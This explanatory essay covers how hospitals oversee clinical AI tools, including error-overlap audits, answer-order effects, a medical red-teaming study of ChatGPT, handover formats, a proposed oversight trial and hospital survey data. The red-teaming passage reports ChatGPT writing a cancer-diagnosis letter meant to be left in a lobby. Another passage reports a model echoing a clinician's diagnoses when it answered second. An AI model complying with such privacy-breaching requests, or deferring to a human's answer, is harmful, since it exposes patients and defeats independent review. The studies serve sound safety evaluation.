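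In the audit, a clinician first records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model receives the same information. Evaluators then score both against a reference standard set in advance and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. The first row of the table uses the percentages in the paper's example. The second row shows an invented model with the same accuracy, but whose errors overlap more with the clinician's.

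| Per 1,000 cases | Both right | Only clinician wrong | Only model wrong | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the example | 845 | 80 | 60 | 15 | 86% |
| Invented model with more overlap | 890 | 35 | 15 | 60 | 95% |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases in each row, and each model is wrong in 75. The agreement figures assume that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The second model agrees with the clinician far more often, which a pilot project might well report as a success. But it could correct only 35 of the clinician's errors, while the first could correct 80. If the hospital looked only for disagreements, it would also miss the 60 cases that the clinician and the second model both got wrong.

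Even the first model shares more errors with the clinician than chance would produce. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases, or about seven in 1,000. In the example, both are wrong in 15, or 2.1 times as many. The correlation between the errors is only about 0.10, but when errors are rare, a small correlation can double the number that both reviewers miss.

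Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital set a limit in advance, such as 1.2 times the overlap expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases that could lead to serious harm. This may be too demanding. They calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 cases, let alone repeat this after every significant update. A more generous limit would require fewer cases. Hospitals could also pool their cases, though the result would be less informative about any one hospital's clinicians.

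Amoei and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether clinicians and AI make different errors. Zöller and colleagues compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that a physician's errors differed more from a model's than one model's errors did from another's. This supports pairing a physician with a model over pairing two models. In mammography, however, Jiang and colleagues found that cancers hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

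Reviewers can also lose their independence when they see each other's work. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared workflows in which an AI gave either the first or the second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*, both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Amoei and colleagues report a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial that may help explain why. The model's list included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second and in 3% when it answered first.

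Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their judgement before they see the model's. The 48% figure is a reason to also hide the clinician's answer from the model until the model has given its own. If the two answers differ, the case should go to a second clinician who has seen neither.

A hospital could apply the same four-way count to its review committee by giving a clinician and an engineer the same set of tools with known defects, having them write separate reports, and counting the defects that both missed. This would test the assumption behind dividing the checks, that different professions overlook different things.

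### Clinicians and engineers testing ChatGPT together

The closest experiment with mixed teams is a red-teaming event, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. The teams wrote 376 prompts based on realistic clinical tasks, such as summarising a note or planning a treatment. The prompts produced 1,504 answers from four versions of ChatGPT, one of which the researchers tested after the event. Six medically trained reviewers examined the answers again.

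They judged 303 answers, or 20.1%, inappropriate. About half of these contained false statements, a third showed bias, and some had more than one problem. In one prompt, a doctor requested a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer and planned to leave it in the lobby of the patient's office. ChatGPT wrote the letter. A doctor who checked only the medical content might have been satisfied, but leaving the letter in a lobby would be a serious breach of privacy.

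The results do not compare mixed teams with teams from one profession, so they do not show whether mixing helped. Eighty clinicians might have found as many problems, or more. Medically trained people made the final judgements, and the results do not separate what the engineers contributed. Chang and colleagues mention no compliance staff among the participants, although the reviewers flagged 31 answers for privacy. A privacy specialist might have written harder prompts.

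A hospital also should not expect an error rate of 20.1%, since the participants were looking for failures and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The comparison between versions is more useful. The oldest version answered 279 prompts appropriately, but 81 of those prompts (29%) produced a failure in at least one newer version. Some of these failures may be chance, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even so, a hospital should rerun its test prompts after every update, even when the vendor reports that the new version is better overall.

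*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, found seven studies that used red teaming. It credits teams of clinicians, computer scientists, bioethicists and others with identifying weaknesses more comprehensively. This is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing these teams with teams of the same size from one field.

Some evidence suggests that different professions at least look for different things. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, interviewed 18 specialists about validating AI agents in drug development. Technical staff put more emphasis on an agent's architecture, its permissions and the records it leaves. Clinical, operational and governance staff more often emphasised whether the agent suited the workflow, who was accountable and what evidence they needed for approval. This fits the idea that a mixed team considers a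 wider range of problems, but people who stress different concerns in an interview can still overlook the same defect in a real tool.

*VITAL* also describes how a defect can arise between two parts that both work. An agent that ranks hospitals as sites for a drug trial might correctly read the trial's requirements and retrieve each hospital's past recruitment, but fail to pass on each hospital's current capacity. The ranking would then be misleading, although a specialist who checked either part alone would find nothing wrong.

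### Double checks and shift handovers

Hospitals had second checks and handoffs long before they had AI. Reviewers of an AI tool need the same independence as a nurse who double-checks a dose. Before a nurse gives a high-risk medicine such as insulin, a second nurse may check the dose. The second nurse can catch an arithmetic error by working out the dose afresh, but may just agree if the first nurse says "four units, is that right?", much as the model did when it answered after the clinician.

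Results from double-checking medicines cannot show how many defects a committee would catch. Two nurses checking a dose have the same training and can compare it with the prescription. A committee has no equivalent document stating the right alert threshold for a sepsis tool, and an engineer cannot repeat a physician's judgement to see whether it was correct. A committee's mistake may also affect thousands of patients rather than one.

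Shift handovers are a closer comparison for how information is passed on. I-PASS is a fixed format for telling the next doctor about a patient. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, note that medical errors and preventable harm fell significantly in paediatric training programmes that introduced it. They describe this as an association, so other changes may account for part of the fall. Researchers mostly counted errors afterwards instead of measuring the quality of each handover, so it is hard to know which part of the format helped.

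A similar format might suit some handoffs of AI tools. When a project team hands a sepsis alert to the ward, the team could state how serious a missed alert would be, what the tool does, who has each remaining task, and what to do if the number of alerts suddenly falls. The ward's clinical owner would then repeat the plan back. This would probably take little effort and be useful, although I-PASS's results with patients don't prove that the format would work with software.

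But I-PASS improves a conversation that would happen anyway, because a doctor at the end of a shift knows that a colleague is taking over. The laboratory manager and the pharmacist in the earlier examples had nothing to prompt such a conversation, so a better format would not have helped them.

In their own experiment, Bishop and colleagues studied what a handover report should contain. Participants worked on several tasks under time pressure, with interruptions, and then wrote a report for a successor. Software combined each report with the computer's log of the work, marked any conflicts between them and recorded the source of each fact. In 13 such cases, the combined version preserved more useful information than the report or the log alone. A language model given both directly produced reports that were about as useful but contained considerably more misinformation. The participants'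 reports also contained advice on strategy that was in none of the logs.

This is relevant to incident reports about AI, where a nurse might write that the alert never fired while the log shows that it fired on a screen nobody was watching. A report that kept both accounts and showed where they conflicted would help the engineer more than a summary that mentioned only one. However, 13 cases from a controlled task are not much evidence about hospitals. The researchers also estimated how much searching a report would save a hypothetical successor, rather than having someone take over the work. In addition, the experiment always had a log of the relevant events, but a hospital may discover after an incident that nobody saved the tool's inputs.

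### How to test three-role oversight directly

A direct test could begin as a simulation, so no patient would be at risk. Teams would review files on realistic AI tools, some with planted defects. Each file would contain the vendor's claims, sample data, the contract, the approved use and a description of the ward, and reviewers could ask for more tests. A named decision-maker would then approve, restrict or refuse the tool. Four arms would separate the effects of extra people, mixed expertise and meetings.

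| Arm | Reviewers | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | One clinician with three times the hours | Writes one report |
| Three clinicians | Three clinicians | Write separate reports |
| Mixed, separate | Clinician, engineer and compliance officer | Write separate reports |
| Mixed, joint | Clinician, engineer and compliance officer | Write separate reports, then meet |

Every arm should have the same total staff hours, including time spent in the meeting. Otherwise the joint arm might perform better only because its members worked longer. The decision-makers should have similar experience in every arm.

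Suppose each team reviews 12 files. Four describe sound tools, and eight contain one serious defect each: two clinical, two technical, two compliance and two combined, such as the change of lactate units. People outside the trial should base the defects on real incidents and check beforehand that a suitable expert can find them.

The choice of defects can strongly affect the trial's result. Researchers who favoured three-role oversight could make it look good by planting many legal defects, which three clinicians would miss, and a sceptic could plant only clinical ones to do the opposite. The trial should therefore report results for each kind separately. Any overall score should be treated as provisional, since nobody knows how common each kind is in practice.

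The main outcome should be the share of defective tools that the decision-maker stops or restricts for the right reason. Counting every defect that a reviewer mentions would be too generous, because a warning protects no one unless someone acts on it. The trial should also count the sound tools that teams wrongly refuse, since an arm that refused every tool would stop all the defective ones but block the useful ones too. It should also record staff hours and days to a decision.

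The invented coverage figures from earlier can be used to estimate roughly how many teams an experiment would need. In that example, three clinicians found 45% of defects, a mixed team whose members worked separately found 70%, and the same team with a meeting found 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, comparing three clinicians with a mixed team would need about 13 teams in each arm. Showing the benefit of the meeting across all defects would need about 62 teams in each arm. Both estimates assume a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same team.

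But the meeting in that example helped only with combined defects, raising the share found from 27% to 71%. If the researchers planned in advance to measure the meeting's effect by the share of those defects found, about ten teams in each arm would be enough. At two hours per file, the two arms would take about 1,400 reviewer hours instead of about 9,000. If the meeting helped only half as much, they would need about 40 teams in each arm.

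A second stage could test what happens after approval. Each team would oversee a tool in a simulated hospital while researchers changed a laboratory unit, released a vendor update or replaced a guideline without announcing that the change affected the AI. The researchers would measure how long someone with authority took to suspend the tool, and how many simulated patients the tool missed in the meantime. Some teams could use a structured handover note and others their usual emails.

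Reviewers in a simulation know they are being watched and will probably expect defects. Occasionally giving a real committee a defective tool, as suggested earlier, would help to check the results, provided that a safeguard kept the tool away from patients. Finding out whether patients do better would still require comparing hospitals, but those hospitals could use the simulation results to choose which arrangement to try first. For example, a hospital could spend its money on more clinical reviewers if three clinicians did as well as a mixed team, or replace a meeting with separate reports if those worked as well.

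## What surveys and interviews show about who does the checking

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI, such as risk scores, report testing at least some of it on local data. Most also report that several people or committees are accountable for the testing. It is much less clear whether clinicians, engineers and compliance staff all take part, because the largest survey goes to hospitals' IT leaders and does not list compliance staff as an answer option. In interviews, people broadly agree that several professions should assess a tool, but they often cannot say who looks after it once it is in use.

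### How many hospitals test their tools

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their IT, with funding from the US health department. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) presents the department's analysis. The survey received replies from 2,547 acute care hospitals in 2023, a response rate of 58%, and from 2,253 in 2024, a response rate of 51%. The share using predictive AI through their electronic record system rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

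The hospitals that used such models said what share of them they had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system".

| What hospitals evaluated | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least a few models, 2024 | Did not know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 58% | 79% | 18% |

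Few hospitals say they test nothing. For accuracy, 82% had tested something and 15% did not know, which leaves about 3% that had tested nothing. The "don't know" answers are more worrying. The association asks for the survey to be completed by the person who knows most about the hospital's IT, usually the chief information officer, and one in five of these people could not say whether anyone had checked the models for bias. Someone may have checked, but if so, the result never reached the person who answered the survey.

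News reports usually quote lower figures from a 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues. They analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% tested accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% tested for bias. The 61% is a share of the 1,696 hospitals that used models, according to MedTech Dive.

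Both percentages are close to the department's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models. When hospitals that tested only a few models are also counted, the figures from the same survey rise to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The claim that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias therefore seems to depend on the stricter count.

Even the stricter count may include weak tests. The question doesn't specify when or how a model was tested, so a hospital could count a test from 2019, or one that the vendor ran on the hospital's data. The question also covers models with no direct role in care, so a hospital could truthfully report testing most of its models without having tested its sepsis alert. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 67% used it for scheduling and 61% for billing.

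Hospitals that did not reply may also test their models less. The department weighted the answers for characteristics such as size, ownership and region, but could not weight them for interest in AI. If only half of the non-responding hospitals with predictive AI had tested most of their models for accuracy, the true figure for 2024 would be about 61% instead of 71%.

The fall in the response rate also makes the trend hard to interpret. Suppose none of the hospitals that stopped replying tested most of their models, and nothing else changed. The fall in the response rate from 58% to 51% would then raise the figure for accuracy from 63% to about 72%, which is the whole reported improvement. It would raise the figure for bias from 44% to only 50%, about half the reported improvement. This assumption is extreme, so some of the progress is probably real, especially on bias.

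### Who is accountable for the testing

In 2024 the association also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models. Hospitals could choose several answers:

- a committee or task force specifically for predictive models (66%)
- heads of divisions or departments (60%)
- a committee with a wider job, such as one for clinical decision support (56%)
- a designated senior executive, such as the chief information officer (55%)
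- IT staff (41%)
- none of these (3%).

Three-quarters of hospitals chose more than one option, and 58% chose at least three. Chang and colleagues compare this with the "three lines of defence" in financial firms, where front-line operations, risk managers and internal auditors each check quantitative models. The comparison goes further than the survey supports, because hospitals had no way to report that risk managers or auditors took part. They could report legal or compliance staff only as unnamed members of a committee. A hospital whose AI committee consists of a doctor, an engineer and a lawyer would therefore give the same answer as one whose committee consists of three IT managers.

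The survey therefore cannot show how common three-role oversight is. The next results are unlikely to show this either, because the American Hospital Association's latest questionnaire (2026) offers essentially the same choices.

The association also does not ask how often a committee meets or whether it has ever restricted a tool, so some of the reported committees may be inactive. When a respondent chooses several answers, several people may check each tool, or each may assume that another has checked it. Respondents also describe their own institutions, so a chief information officer who selects "designated senior executive" may be describing his own role.

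Asking about one tool would reveal more. The 2026 questionnaire already asks some hospitals whether they routinely use an algorithm to detect sepsis. The association could ask those that do for the job title of the person who monitors it, the date of its last review, and what changed as a result. A hospital that had not monitored and reviewed the algorithm would find these questions harder to answer well.

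Leading research institutions report having committees even more often. For *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024), Idnay, Xu and colleagues invited leaders of 64 federally supported American research centres to complete a survey about generative AI. They received 36 complete responses, 21 of which also covered an affiliated hospital. Of the 36 institutions, 28 reported having a formal committee or task force for generative AI, and 29 reported that a cross-functional committee led decisions on using it.

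Some groups were left out even at institutions with a committee. Senior leaders helped with decisions at 34 of the 36 institutions, while nurses, patients and community representatives were involved significantly less often. The institutions without a formal committee involved no patients or community representatives. Leaving out nurses could weaken oversight, since nurses got Michigan's sepsis alerts paused. Most of these committees also had little experience, since 27 of the institutions were still experimenting with generative AI.

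Much less is known about how hospitals test generative AI. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, 31.5% of American acute care hospitals were using it in their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The title of a newer paper, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, suggests that it may since have overtaken predictive AI. But the department's figures on testing cover only predictive AI.

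The 2026 questionnaire also covers testing of generative AI, but its example of accuracy is "usefulness of generated text". Doctors might well find a discharge summary useful because it is clear and saves them ten minutes, even if it leaves out a drug allergy. A hospital could therefore survey its doctors about usefulness and report that it had evaluated accuracy, without checking any summaries against patients' records.

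### Hospitals with fewer resources

Whether a hospital belongs to a health system makes a much larger difference to testing than its size does. In the table below, the first column of figures gives the share of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. The other columns appear to give the share of those hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, since they fit the national figures for that measure.

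| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested for bias | Evaluated after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

For accuracy, the gap between the smallest and largest hospitals is 9 percentage points, but the gap between independent hospitals and members of a system is 35, up from 22 a year earlier. The figure for system members rose from 66% to 76%. The figure for independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, which could easily be chance because the 2024 sample included only about 170 that used predictive AI.

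A health system can employ one team of data scientists for all its hospitals, so part of this gap is surely real. But part of it may come from the wording of the question, which accepts data from "your hospital or health system". If a system of 20 hospitals tests an alert at its main site, all 20 can say they evaluated it, even those whose patients weren't in the test. An independent hospital has to do its own test to give the same answer. The survey is therefore likely to overstate how many hospitals test AI on their own patients, especially among system members.

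Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. Combining the columns, about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members used it without reporting that they had tested most of their models for accuracy. On this rough measure, patients at the two kinds of hospital are about equally likely to encounter largely untested models. But far more system members use models they have tested, so their patients are more likely to benefit from AI that works.

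Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins and those that developed their own models tested more, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas were less likely to use models at all. This fits the costs described earlier, but it doesn't show that more money would lead a hospital to test more, because well-funded hospitals may also have more researchers who want to publish the results.

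The finding about in-house models is not surprising, because a hospital that can build a model has the staff and data to test it. But a test counts as local evaluation in the survey even if the engineers who built the model ran it.

None of these figures shows whether patients do better where hospitals test more. The association sells the survey data, so researchers could match hospitals' answers to their patients' outcomes. A simple comparison would mislead, because hospitals that test more also tend to be richer and to belong to hospital systems, and their patients might do better anyway. A more convincing study would follow hospitals over several years and check whether outcomes improved more at those that began testing than at similar hospitals that had not.

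### What people in different roles want from a review

Interviews can show why people do or do not check a tool, but those published include few compliance staff. For *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) interviewed 89 people between April 2022 and January 2023. Seventy worked at partner organisations, mostly large American health systems. Of those 70, 34 had technical roles, 19 operational, 12 clinical and only five regulatory. The other 19 interviewees were outside experts, more than half of whom were experts on bias.

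Compliance staff are much better represented in Kramer and colleagues' interviews about FAIR-AI, Advocate Health's review process. Over two rounds, the researchers interviewed five executives, eight data developers, and 11 leaders from risk, compliance and legal departments. The first round, held before Advocate designed the process, also included five patients and five clinicians. The second took place shortly after Advocate approved it.

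Before the review process was designed, people's three main priorities were to balance the organisation's tolerance for risk against a tool's potential benefits, ensure direct human oversight, and speed up the review of low-risk tools. Patients and clinicians stressed that clinicians should keep control of decisions about care, with AI only supporting them. Afterwards, interviewees wanted reviews to be timely, transparent and consistent, and they wanted tools to be monitored in use. They also asked for staff education, ways to inform diverse patients, continued refinement of the process, and a fit with the organisation's priorities and regulatory standards.

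The items on these lists can conflict, even though few people would object to any one of them. A compliance leader who wants consistent reviews may want the same questions asked about every tool, while a developer who wants a timely review would rather skip the ones that don't apply. The usual compromise is to sort tools by risk. Robert Eardley, chief information officer of University Hospitals in Cleveland, told Becker's Hospital Review that his organisation would create tiers of approval so that lower-risk uses could move forward quickly. That should help with a tool that predicts missed appointments, but for a tool near the boundary between two tiers, the disagreement shifts to who decides its tier.

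It would be useful to know whether compliance staff are more cautious than executives or developers, but Kramer and colleagues' summary of the interviews lists risk tolerance only as a general theme, without identifying which group wanted to accept more risk. Wells and colleagues, who developed FAIR-AI, keep the interview data private to protect participants, including senior leaders. This is reasonable, and people probably spoke more freely because of it, but outsiders cannot check who disagreed with whom.

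Participants told Kim and colleagues that a clinical leader with a connection to a vendor could start buying a tool without a thorough central evaluation. Some organisations had set up enterprise-wide committees to prevent this. Participants also insisted that clinicians must help evaluate algorithms, complaining that this was typically done by business administrators who knew too little about patient care.

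Participants in the 2022–23 interviews widely agreed that clinicians, technical experts and data scientists should evaluate tools together, and repeatedly. This supports part of the case for three-role oversight. However, the health systems in the study had joined a partnership to improve how hospitals adopt AI, and the researchers recruited some participants through earlier interviewees. Hospitals that saw little need for such reviews were therefore unlikely to be in the sample.

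The second round of the FAIR-AI interviews included no clinicians or patients. Executives, compliance leaders and developers commented on the finished process, all judging their own employer's new scheme before it had much of a record. They could say whether it seemed clear and fast enough, but not whether an emergency doctor could find the time to complete the form.

### Who monitors a running tool, and who may stop it

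The 2022–23 interviews showed no clear owner for monitoring. Participants often recommended a central group with its own resources. They thought clinical, statistical and technical staff should ideally be jointly accountable, but did not include compliance staff in that group. They also wanted clinicians, particularly those who use the tools, to act as owners, but recognised that many already had too much to do.

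These wishes conflict because a central group has more time for monitoring but hears less about changes on the wards. Nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone had measured which group notices problems sooner.

Hospitals also varied in how often they monitored their tools, from continuously to once every three years. Staff turnover was the biggest difficulty in checking how people used the tools, because new staff needed training and people tended to stop using older tools when newer ones arrived. Participants therefore wanted thorough documentation and dedicated monitoring roles.

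The problem probably persists. In *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* (2026), participants considered monitoring necessary but inconsistently developed. They thought it would last only if it became routine and did not depend on one person's initiative. Their suggestions included logs, audits, regular meetings and planned handovers. One participant proposed adding customer complaints to a list for the team to discuss every week. The study concerned fairness, but such weekly discussions would also help with other faults, as long as someone is responsible for keeping the list.

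The interviews are compatible with the survey, in which 79% of hospitals evaluated at least a few models after launch. A hospital that checks a tool once every three years can truthfully report an evaluation after launch. It can also name a committee, a department head and an executive as accountable while nobody in particular routinely checks the dashboard. The interviews are also older, so some hospitals may have improved since then, and they cover far fewer organisations.

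The interviews contain even less about who may stop a tool. Many of Kim and colleagues' participants had never updated or withdrawn a model, so they described what they hoped would happen. They expected to withdraw a tool if it performed poorly, raised safety concerns, lost its funding or had a better replacement. They found the decision very hard when nobody was clearly responsible for monitoring, but agreed that a serious safety problem called for an urgent decision. In the few real withdrawals they described, hospitals retired software built during the peak of the COVID-19 pandemic because it was no longer useful, which is much easier than switching off a tool that a department relies on.

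The association's 2026 questionnaire has no question about who can pause a tool, and Advocate's interviewees did not include the power to stop one among the elements they called critical. Neither source therefore shows how many hospitals would let a nurse, an engineer or a compliance officer suspend an alert at the weekend, or how many would make them wait for Monday's meeting. A hospital can test its own arrangements by phoning the ward one weekend, saying that the alert has failed, and timing how long it takes to reach someone who is allowed to turn it off.
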